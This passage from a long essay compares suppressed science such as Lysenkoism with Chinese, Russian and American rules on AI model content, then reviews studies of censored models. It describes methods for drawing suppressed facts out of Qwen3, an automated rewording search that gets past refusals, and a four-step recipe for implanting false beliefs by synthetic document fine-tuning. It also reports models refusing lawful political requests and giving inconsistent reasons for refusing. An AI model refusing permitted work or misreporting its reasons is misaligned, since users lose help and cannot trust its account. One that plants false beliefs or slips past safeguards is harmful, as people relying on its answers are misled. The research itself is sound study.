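2. In each round, 20 scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients. Every success multiplies the odds in its favour by 55/45 and every failure divides them by the same amount, so only successes minus failures matter.
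3. An average trial has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a score of +1. A policy maker who listens to ten of the scientists therefore gets +10 a round.
4. By bad luck, about 26% of trials have fewer than five successes, and their average score is about −3. The propagandist finds about five of these in each round and passes them on, for a total of about −16.
5. The policy maker's total moves by about −6 a round. She grows more certain of the false answer while the scientists, who receive no propaganda, become nearly certain of the true one.

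Part of the −16 comes from trials that the policy maker has heard about directly. If she ignored the repeats, the −16 would fall to about −8 and she would slowly approach the truth. But a policy maker who listened to only five scientists would still be misled, with +5 against −12. Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations without double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker but had much the same effect.

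Larger trials are the best defence against the propagandist. With 100 patients in each trial, the ten scientists contribute +100 a round, while the propagandist still contributes only about −16, because large trials seldom point the wrong way. A propagandist who pays for research should therefore split it into the smallest possible studies and publish only those that point the wrong way. Even so, Weatherall and colleagues found that passing on other people's results often works better. It costs less and requires no fraud.

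The policy makers in the model are too trusting, since they never ask why the propagandist sends only one kind of result. But discounting suspicious sources has its own risks. O'Connor and Weatherall found in *Scientific Polarization* (2017) that if scientists give less weight to evidence from people they disagree with, the community can split into lasting camps. A simulation cannot prove that propaganda delayed action on smoking, but the propaganda model gives good reason to doubt that honest data alone will protect the public. A Soviet farm official after 1948 was worse off than anyone in that model, because he heard only from the propagandist.

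### Funding that selects researchers

Money can move a field towards an error without changing anyone's mind. In the heart-drug case, Morganroth's views did not change when he began working with companies. Companies funded him because his method made their drugs look good, and the funding let him publish a great deal. He became influential in the field and chaired a conference that manufacturers arranged on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Winkle also had industry money at first, but the companies cancelled his contracts when he noticed possibly deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more strictly.

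Holman and Bruner tested whether this could happen even if money never influenced any researcher. They modelled 20 researchers, each with a method that makes a drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. Researchers occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the method of someone in the group, with more productive researchers more likely to be copied. A company then gives extra resources to anyone whose method favours its drug enough. If a researcher who runs 75 trials a round gets money for 100 more, she becomes 2.3 times as likely to be copied by the next newcomer. The group found the truth less often the more money the company gave, even though every researcher in the model was honest and reasoned correctly.

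An independent funder made matters worse if it supported the most productive researchers, because company money had helped make them productive. It improved the group's accuracy when it ignored work that companies had paid for. Company funding had no such effect if all the researchers used the same method from the start, because there were then no differences in method to select among. But a field with a single method has no rival method to expose its mistakes.

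Lysenko's allies also determined who trained the next generation, but they went further by dismissing their rivals, so Soviet students after 1948 could not choose a geneticist as their teacher. Lown's group at Harvard, by contrast, kept its posts and its method, and researchers who doubted the drugs still attended the conferences, though the companies' conference excluded them as speakers.

### Who is allowed to judge?

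The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that science corrects itself because nobody is in charge of it. In *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), he compares researchers to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for gaps opened by a neighbour's latest piece. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own. These overlaps link fields as distant as astronomy and medicine, so authority is "established between scientists, not above them". Physicists and biologists can therefore criticize a mistaken chemist without a superior's permission.

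Polanyi thought there should be limits to scientists' open-mindedness. He gave the example of an experiment that the physicist Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire an impossible amount of energy. Other physicists could find no fault with it but ignored it, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing. He admitted that such habits sometimes suppress good work for a while, as happened with Wegener, but considered them necessary to keep out cranks. He also wrote that few laboratories would welcome another test of whether organisms inherit acquired traits. So Western biologists also discouraged research on Lysenko's question, but a researcher who pursued it risked only a rejected paper.

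Polanyi went too far in claiming that central direction brings research almost to a standstill. Soviet physicists did excellent work while the state set many of their priorities. He answered that they succeeded by choosing their own problems, which may be true but is hard to test. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes his warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks his main conclusions should be more moderate.

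The American sociologist Robert Merton explained the same self-correction by the rules that scientists enforce on one another. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists four: scientists should judge a claim without regard to who made it, share their findings, answer to their peers instead of serving private interests, and test every belief. Merton did not assume that scientists are unusually honest; he thought fraud was rare because fellow experts check results. He expected pseudo-science to appear when experts lose this control, particularly when a scientist can appeal to laymen instead. Lysenko did this when he bypassed biologists and appealed to officials and then to Stalin. *Cooperation, Creativity and Closure* lends Merton some support with a formal model in which a community's ability to settle a question depends critically on how far its members follow such norms.

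The heart-drug case is awkward for both Polanyi and Merton. Cardiologists published, disagreed at conferences and answered to a regulator, yet patients still died from the drugs for a decade. Free criticism did not prevent the error, but it allowed cardiologists to run the trial that ended it, and many of the company-funded researchers helped lead that trial.

### Silence, and rulers who believe what they hear

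People who know that a claim is false often keep quiet if speaking is dangerous. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which he defines as the choice of a public preference "that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). He extended the idea to knowledge, since people who pretend to agree with a policy usually have to hide what they know about it. Sergei Vavilov's diary and the breeders who credited their wheat to Michurin are Soviet examples.

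Silence makes it very hard to tell how many people agree. Suppose ten biologists all think a theory is false. The first will say so alone, the second will speak once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, so all ten soon speak. If the second biologist is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, the first speaks alone and the other nine stay silent, although all ten still think the theory is false. The scientists who wrote to the Central Committee against Lysenko in 1955 avoided this problem by collecting some 300 signatures before sending the letter, so that nobody had to go first in public.

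The silence also harms the ruler. In the chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe recalls the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every available prize for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. Wintrobe argues that the more subjects fear a ruler, the less he knows about what they think and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

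Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a model. If the ruler is popular, the public always shows support. If he is unpopular, it still shows support with probability *q*, which rises with repression. A ruler who begins by giving himself a probability *p* of being popular should, after seeing support, revise this to

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

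If *p* is 30%, public support raises it to 81% in a mild regime where *q* is 10%, but only to 32% in a harsh one where *q* is 90%. Public support in the harsh regime is therefore almost no evidence at all. The formula also applies to a farming technique if *p* is the chance that the technique works and *q* is the chance that managers praise it when it doesn't.

Gehlbach and colleagues dispute Wintrobe's claim that repression must leave a ruler less secure. A very repressive ruler can call out his security forces whenever there might be a threat, without knowing whether it is real. A moderately repressive ruler can hold elections that the opposition has some chance of winning. If he wins, the opposition does not challenge him, even though he sometimes wins by fraud. But neither security forces nor elections improve wheat harvests, so a ruler with a false theory of heredity has no such substitute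 for information. Secret advice can help, and Soviet leaders did receive frank secret reports about how far behind their computers were. Such advice works only if the leader has not already taken a side, as Stalin had in biology.

### What did politics add?

| Condition | Continental drift | Heart drugs | Soviet genetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or noisy feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unreported failures | Not a main cause | Some | Widespread |
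| Approval instead of testing | No | Partly: a steadier heartbeat counted as success | Yes, by Stalin |
| Rivals lose posts and students | No general purge | They lost company money and influence | Dismissal, prison or death |
| Little outside contact | No | No | Yes |
| Silence from those who know better | Some caution | Little sign of it | Widespread |

A scientific error can last longer without political protection than with it. Geologists were wrong about continental drift for about fifty years, while Lysenko's theory had political protection for only sixteen. Noisy feedback and unreported failures also occur without political pressure, though Soviet politics made failures much more dangerous to report.

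The errors differ most clearly in what their opponents lacked. Wegener's supporters needed evidence from the sea floor, and skeptical cardiologists needed a large trial. Opinion changed quickly once researchers had these. Soviet geneticists already had the evidence. Kolmogorov had published his analysis of the peas in 1940, biologists abroad were adding to the case every year, and Lysenko's own farm records were enough to refute his claims about milk. The geneticists lacked permission to use this evidence, and after 1948 a single decision could deny that permission to every university, journal and laboratory at once.

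## What do governments now demand of AI models?

China, Russia and the United States each have rules about the political content of AI models. Most of these rules concern values, national history or the conduct of the government, and none protects a named scientific theory the way the Soviet state protected Lysenko's after 1948. The rules differ a great deal between the three countries in how many models they cover and in what happens to a company that breaks them.

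### China: tests before release

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", twelve terms that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendship. Terms like friendship are hard to measure in a model, but the same article also bans specific content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the national image, threats to national unity, terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information. Most of this list came from older internet law, so Chinese companies already had long experience of what censors remove. Censorship extends to questions of fact, such as how many people soldiers killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which publishers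 in China cannot discuss.

A government standards committee turned the list into tests in February 2024, and a national standard that keeps most of them took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers must reject any source of training text if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also check at least 4,000 items of the text by hand, and 96% of those must be acceptable. Testers then ask the finished model at least 1,000 questions, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. They also use two special sets of at least 300 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes.

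Because of the second set, a developer cannot pass with a model that declines every political question. The model has to answer many of them acceptably. Unlike an open refusal, an approved answer does not alert a scientist to the political restrictions on the model.

The thresholds also push developers who want to be sure of passing to train stricter models than the standard requires. A model that correctly refuses 96% of the questions it should refuse will answer 12 out of 300 on average, which is within the limit of 15. But about 15% of the time it will, by chance, answer 16 or more and fail the test. If it refuses 98%, the risk of failing is well under 1%.

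Any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means any public chatbot, must also go through a security assessment and register with the regulator. Provincial offices first test the model with their own questions. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order corrections, suspend the service and impose penalties under other laws. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the top fine for failing to stop banned content to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

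The measures formally exempt research. They do not apply to universities, companies or institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, an exemption missing from the regulator's first draft in April 2023. But a company that has trained one model to pass the tests has little reason to train another for laboratories, so scientists who use the ordinary commercial models get the same fine-tuned models as everyone else. They could instead run a pre-trained model that nobody has fine-tuned, though its developer may already have filtered the training text.

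### Russia: a test for favoured models

In March 2026 the Russian government published a draft law covering the whole field of AI, with restrictions on foreign systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Lawyers, businesses and even some state bodies criticised it heavily. In June legislators replaced it with a narrower bill, which Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026, *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*). The law has only 13 articles and leaves most of the detail to later decrees (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*).

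Russia's AI law applies to large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, and creates two privileged kinds, "sovereign" and "national". According to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (Pepeliaev Group, 2026), Russian citizens or the state must control the developer of either kind, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. Both kinds must also conform to Russian legislation and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The developer of a sovereign model must control every stage and be able to repeat the whole process, including the training, while a national model may contain foreign open-source components. These provisions take effect on 1 March 2027.

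Putin listed the values in a 2022 decree. Most, such as mercy, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material, imply nothing a scientist could measure, though "historical memory" is closer to a factual claim. The requirement to conform to Russian legislation probably matters more for factual questions. Since 2022 it has been a crime in Russia to spread "knowingly false information" about the armed forces, and courts have treated the Defence Ministry's account as the truth. The opposition politician Ilya Yashin was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for discussing the killing of civilians in Bucha. A model that contradicted the official account of such events could hardly conform to the law.

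The ministry of digital development published draft rules for the test on 27 November. According to Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026), developers will have to describe their model's architecture and training to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and let the institute ask the model any number of questions on any subject. A government commission will then decide on the model's status, and developers can contest the findings. In August officials had planned to let several accredited laboratories do the testing, which would have given developers an alternative to the institute.

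TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России* (2026) adds that the institute will compare the model's answers with reference data, partly using other AI models as graders. The ministry plans to publish the test questions and update them no more than once a year. This will let developers train on the questions and outsiders see what officials ask about.

A model that fails the test is legal, and its developer pays no fine, but it cannot become sovereign or national and so loses access to state support. Interfax (2026) reports that the government can also reserve state information systems and other "sensitive" areas for approved models. Existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). *Federal Law No. 324-FZ extends "traditional values"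 restrictions to online audiovisual content* (Bondarev, 2026) describes a harsher rule for film distributors, who have been banned since March 2026 from distributing works that "discredit" the same values.

The test should be cheap. The ministry expects it to cost developers 498 million roubles over six years. Divided among the 1,490 developers it says might be affected, that is about 334,000 roubles ($4,000) each. The computing requirements are much harder to meet. Each cluster a developer uses must perform at least one quintillion operations per second for a national model and four quintillion for a sovereign one.

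Russian scientists can still use other models, and the law neither exempts research nor regulates it directly. But the government will list the sectors where people may use only approved models, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law*. Most Russian scientists work for state institutions, so if the list includes universities and research institutes, the test would determine which models most of the country's researchers can use.

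Some of these models are built on a model that was already subject to Chinese censorship. An industry source quoted in Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) expected the state-controlled bank Sberbank's model to qualify as sovereign and the technology company Yandex's as national. Yandex built one version of its model from the parameters of Qwen, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, as Kuteynikov and Popovets point out, and two other Russian companies also build on Qwen. A model could therefore pass the Russian test and still answer questions about Taiwan in line with the Chinese government's position.

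### The United States: conditions on government purchases

Donald Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. The order states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private models (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI.

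The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can therefore comply by disclosing its instructions to the model.

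As written, the truth-seeking principle is close to the opposite of a protected claim. But the order also names one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as a threat to the truth. DEI refers to policies meant to help groups who have faced discrimination. The order says models have absorbed concepts from it, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Both terms carry political meaning, but they also raise factual questions. Economists have tested one of these questions by sending employers matching job applications under names typical of white and Black Americans, and have repeatedly found that the applications with white-sounding names get more replies. A model has to report this to be truthful, but a vendor might worry that an official would see the answer as ideology.

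*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (White House Office of Management and Budget, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for items such as a summary of the model's training and testing, the rules for its use, and a way for users to report biased answers. The guidance does not apply to free open-source models or to a contractor's incidental use of AI for administration, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. If a vendor breaks the principles and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

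In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's main purchasing agency, proposed a contract clause that went further by requiring vendors to let the government use a model for any lawful purpose. Vendors also could not let the model refuse a task because of company policies. Industry groups objected that the clause would override ordinary commercial terms and make contractors responsible for models that other companies had built.

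The Pentagon faced the same problem when it issued its own guidance on 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the covering memo describes compliance as mandatory and supplies standard contract wording that officials can adapt to each purchase. In an attachment, the Pentagon acknowledges that a contractor further from the model's developer will have less information about the model.

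Agencies judge compliance mostly from these documents. Hickok (2026) criticised the budget office for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for examining existing contracts too lightly. The government's own laboratories have to follow the order when they buy a model, but university researchers generally do not have to because they buy their own.

### How the three differ

| | China | Russia | United States |
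|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Services open to the public in mainland China | Models seeking sovereign or national status | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Political requirement | Core socialist values and no banned content | Russian law and traditional values | Truthfulness and no hidden ideological judgements |
| Who checks | The regulator, before release | One Academy institute, under the draft rules | The purchasing agency, mostly from the vendor's documents |
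| Penalty | Suspension and fines | No status and no state support | Loss of the contract, plus removal costs |
| Research use | Exempt if the model is not offered to the public | No exemption, and possible limits in listed sectors | Covered only when an agency buys the model |

A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer the public a chatbot that fails the political tests. A Russian company can, but it gives up state support and perhaps its state customers. An American company faces political requirements only when it sells to the federal government, and it can satisfy them by disclosing its model's leanings.

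### The case for the rules and the case against them

Developers already put somebody's values into a model when they fine-tune it, so models are not neutral before a government intervenes. In February 2024 Google's Gemini, asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943, produced several who were Black or Asian. Google apologised and temporarily stopped it from generating pictures of people. The error came from an attempt to make the pictures more diverse, and the American order cites cases like it. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado gave 24 chatbots standard political questionnaires and found that most answered left of centre. Such questionnaires are a crude measure, but the finding gives American conservatives a reason to be suspicious.

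Putin has said that a model trained on "foreign values" passes them on to people without their noticing, and that Russia must therefore control how its own models behave. Chinese officials can point out that newspapers and websites in China already follow the same content rules, and that if chatbots were exempt, any publisher could avoid the rules by using one.

These arguments support some of the requirements better than others. A country that fears foreign influence or a sudden loss of service has good reason to want its own models and data centres, but those fears do not by themselves justify having an official institute grade the models' answers. Disclosure deals with hidden bias more directly than a test of values does, because it lets users judge the bias for themselves.

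Critics of the Russian law think the test is its main purpose. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026) traces the concern with foreign AI to Russian military writing, which has treated the nation's values as a battlefield since at least 2014. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) argues that Moscow now wants to export its system of state control. Military journals can explain why officials care about values, but they are weak evidence of how the institute will grade an answer about the birth rate, for example.

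The rules are vague in all three countries. Nobody can state in advance which answers conform to mercy or friendship, and American vendors have to guess when a research finding counts as dogma. Companies will tend to be cautious, as Soviet editors were during the campaign against cybernetics. They risk very little by refusing a question, but they may lose a licence or a contract if an answer angers officials. The rules alone do not show whether this caution also makes models less capable.

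### Who decides on research money?

Governments can also influence science without regulating any model, by choosing which projects to fund. In August 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to have political appointees review new grants, and required those grants to advance the president's priorities. Expert reviewers still advise, but appointees may not routinely defer to them. In 2026 the administration proposed rules that would extend this arrangement and give appointees the final say on a large share of American science. *Here's what happens when you put politicians in charge of science* (Saey, 2026), in Science News, covers the proposal alongside the history of Lysenko.

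The administration's defenders reasonably argue that elected leaders should answer for public money and that expert reviewers have biases of their own. Congress and presidents have always set broad priorities, such as the war on cancer. But an appointee who can reject a single study can reject it for its likely findings, and scientists who need the next grant will notice. The federal government funds more than half of the research at American universities, so few of them could replace the money. Unlike Soviet geneticists, they can seek some funding from private foundations, companies and state governments. In China, an office of the Communist Party's propaganda department runs the main national fund for the social sciences.

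AI makes this kind of control easier. In 2025 staff from Trump's Department of Government Efficiency pasted short descriptions of humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related to DEI. They used the answers to help choose which grants to cancel, and the government ended more than a thousand. The staff put the political test in their question, so no one had to train the model to follow a doctrine.

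### Lysenko as an accusation

Opposed political camps now accuse each other of Lysenkoism. *Can we compare Donald Trump's health chief to Soviet science boss* (Crease, 2025), a Physics World column by the philosopher Robert Crease, compares Lysenko with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee, cancelled nearly $500 million in vaccine contracts and had an official website changed to reflect his views on autism. Crease acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since Stalin killed and imprisoned opponents while the American administration fires them and cuts their funding. He thinks Kennedy compares badly with Lysenko in one respect, because Lysenko was at least a scientist with a plausible aim. Crease wrongly writes that Lysenko had lost his influence by the time Stalin died, although Lysenko kept Khrushchev's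 support until 1964.

From the other side, the chemist Anna Krylov, who grew up in the Soviet Union, compared campaigns in American universities to rename scientific terms and stop honouring certain scientists with the Soviet attacks on genetics and on resonance theory in chemistry, in *The Peril of Politicizing Science* (2021). The physicist Richard Lindzen, a climate change sceptic, has made a similar comparison with climate science. His case is the weakest of these, because many countries, including political rivals, have independently measured the warming he plays down.

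The treatment of researchers who reach unwelcome conclusions is a better guide than the label. In 2025 Kennedy demanded that a medical journal retract a large Danish study that found no link between aluminium in vaccines and childhood diseases. The journal refused, and the study remains in print. Scientists in his own department have less protection, since he can dismiss them and change what their agency publishes. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cancelled a public lecture by the geophysicist Dorian Abbot after activists objected to his criticism of diversity policies. A programme at Princeton hosted him instead, and he kept his post at the University of Chicago.

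## What does training to defer do to a model's knowledge?

A model can give the official answer for quite different reasons. It may still contain the correct answer but seldom produce it. It may have come to treat the false claim as true, so that the claim affects its work even when nobody asks about it. The training may also have shifted its answers on subjects the trainers never mentioned. A scientist can often get round withheld knowledge, but an implanted belief gives no sign that anything is missing. (To say that a model knows or believes a claim means here only that it can state the claim and use it in other tasks.)

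### Knowledge the model withholds

The clearest evidence of suppressed knowledge comes from Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models that anyone can download. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, had another model write 960 questions on 12 subjects that China censors, including the Tiananmen protests, the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. They kept the 100 that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately, used ten of them to tune their methods and tested two Qwen3 models on the other 90. They took their list of correct facts from an American model, GPT-4.1 mini, and counted a fact only if it appeared in at least three of 20 answers and a different model confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts.

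The Qwen3 models usually gave the official version. When the researchers asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, a typical answer was that the government had always protected those traditions. But the same model sometimes answered the question correctly and in detail, which it could hardly have done by luck.

The researchers then tried to get the models to answer correctly more often. They put 16 unrelated questions, with truthful answers from the same model, before the sensitive one. They also dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives the party's answer and an "Unbiased AI" is about to speak. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on examples of honesty. After this training the smaller model, asked each question ten times, gave 73% of the facts, up from 26%. The training examples had nothing to do with China or the sensitive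 subjects, so the facts must already have been in the model.

Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped, though less. So some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. The methods that need no retraining also worked on much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every falsehood.

The models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented a model's answer as another system's work and asked whether it was accurate, the model judged it almost as well as uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Asking the model directly to admit its errors was less reliable, and the smaller model reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones. A scientist who doubts an answer would do better to paste it into a new conversation as somebody else's work than to ask "Are you sure?"

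These percentages do not describe a typical conversation, because the researchers chose questions that the model got wrong. They also favored questions that the model sometimes answered correctly over ones it always refused, which made suppressed knowledge easier to find.

### Refusing in English, deflecting in Chinese

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for example, wrote a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it directed the user to official channels.

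In Chinese, the same models refused requests about China less often, but 23% of their political answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. A deflection refers the user to an official office or hedges so heavily that it gives little help. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore overestimate how open the models are in Chinese.

The models also refused more requests than the government's main concern would require. Research on Chinese censorship has found that censors often leave criticism online and concentrate on messages that could bring people together to act. The models did refuse requests for organising people more often, including 54% of those for organising peaceful support for the government. But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, three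 of the four labelled 95% of the plain criticism correctly, so an inability to tell the two apart does not explain these refusals. The fourth refused to classify some of the requests.

Liu and colleagues point out that a government loses information here, because it learns about grievances and failed policies from criticism. A ruler whose subjects are too frightened to complain suffers a similar loss, but in this case the cause is a company's caution.

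On a separate set of political requests, an automated search for new wordings got the Chinese models to help with 75% of the requests they had at first refused in English. However, the search could make up to 64 attempts at each request, and few users would try that many times.

The study does not show that Chinese law caused any of this. American models also refused 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. When Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models on political and non-political requests of similar severity, the difference between the groups was within the range of chance.

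Models from American companies are also cautious about other governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers ten commercial models from five American companies and DeepSeek. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, sent requests in English from an Australian address and collected 13,524 responses. It asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of these requests when they were about five places where people can criticise the authorities freely, and 34% when they were about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against such criticism.

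Refusal rates differed widely between models. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the freer group and 59% for the stricter one. The reasons models gave for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, in one case saying it could not do this for any political leader, but it produced all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

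This is weak evidence that the models had absorbed anyone's doctrine. A protest flyer can put a person in prison in Thailand, so a developer might train a model to be careful there without wanting to protect the king. When the models gave opinions, they were less likely to recommend supporting the stricter governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests for flyers and poems about these governments, but whenever it answered whether a user should support one of them, the answer was no, and its reasoning nearly always cited human rights. The board says it cannot determine the cause of the refusals.

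Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish caution from censorship. They reduced politically sensitive prompts to their topics and asked seven models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. Most of the models refused even this at least sometimes, though refusing prevented no obvious harm. The method cannot detect answers that omit information or frame it selectively, which are the kind most likely to mislead a scientist.

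### Beliefs that developers can implant

A developer can also make a model accept a false claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning, which works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Another model turns it into about 40,000 documents, such as news stories, textbook passages and academic papers, that take the claim for granted.
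3. The developer adds an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model brings up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. The developer trains the finished model on this mixture in the same way as in pre-training.

The researchers tested whether a model would use each of the 24 false claims as well as repeat it. They mostly used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. One claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For this claim, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Its answers were generally consistent with the false claim.

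They then told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the beliefs survived, and the trained model often tried to persuade its opponent. More time to think didn't correct the beliefs either. A version of Qwen3 recalled in its reasoning that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F. When the researchers only described the false claim in a system prompt, the model went along with it at first but often abandoned it when challenged.

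Finally, they trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate true statements from false ones using only the numbers that represent each statement inside the model. It usually classed the implanted claims as true and the correct versions as false. A stricter probe, designed to find implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events. So inspecting a model's internals does not reliably expose a plausible false belief.

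Claims that contradict basic knowledge were harder to implant. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, so that doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, when the true figure is a quarter. The trained model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as wrong when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text. A subtler claim, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, was easier to implant. The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave the false answer before training, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most of the tests.

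### Why agreement matters more than authority

Slocum and colleagues made three versions of the documents, one with well-known people and institutions, one with believable fictional ones and one with none. The model accepted the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the model's belief on some tests. Making the documents look more realistic mattered much less than making them state the claim directly and agree with one another.

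The penalty that drives this kind of training suggests why. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the documents that discuss a claim affirm it and the rest deny it, and that the model gives probability *p* to an affirmation. Its average penalty is

−*f* log *p* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *f*. If a tenth of the documents deny the claim, the model does best to expect a denial a tenth of the time. If none do, it does best to be certain. The author's reputation appears nowhere in the formula. It can matter only if it helps the model predict which documents will affirm the claim, and it cannot help when they all do.

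The experiment therefore leaves open what happens when respected journals contradict government newspapers. Earlier research suggests that models then favour sources that look reliable. A government could avoid the conflict by controlling all the training text, but a developer who also trains on foreign science would reintroduce it.

Implanting a claim takes fairly little text. The false beliefs usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million word fragments, and the full set of 40,000 cost about $80 to generate. But the model saw these documents at the end of training, where they probably have more influence than the same number scattered through trillions of words.

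Governments may already influence American models through ordinary training text, without instructing the developers. Fortune (2026) reports an audit that put 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to GPT and Claude models. The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages than in English. State media supplying more of the available text in those languages could explain this, but the comparison alone cannot prove it.

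Recent work makes implanted beliefs easier to change. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims from 31 fields, including physics, biology and medicine. Each document followed a short label in the system prompt that stated its claim. The model learned to accept the claims in these labels, including ones it had not seen in training. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that adopted the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 claims.

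Sutradhar and Roger want such models for safety tests, for example to see how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching. But an operator could use the same technique to change a protected claim by editing one line. The beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single claim, and the models abandoned them more often when a user objected. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were still hard to implant.

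They also found that models each trained on documents about one false claim became worse at telling real names from fictional ones. The test mixed real names with Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, and an invented mineral. The models' scores on general knowledge, science and arithmetic hardly changed, so an official who checked only the usual benchmarks would miss the damage.

### A stance that spreads

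A small amount of training on one subject can shift a model's answers on many others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with answers that favoured free markets in one version and leaned left in another. The answers were in dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of training data.

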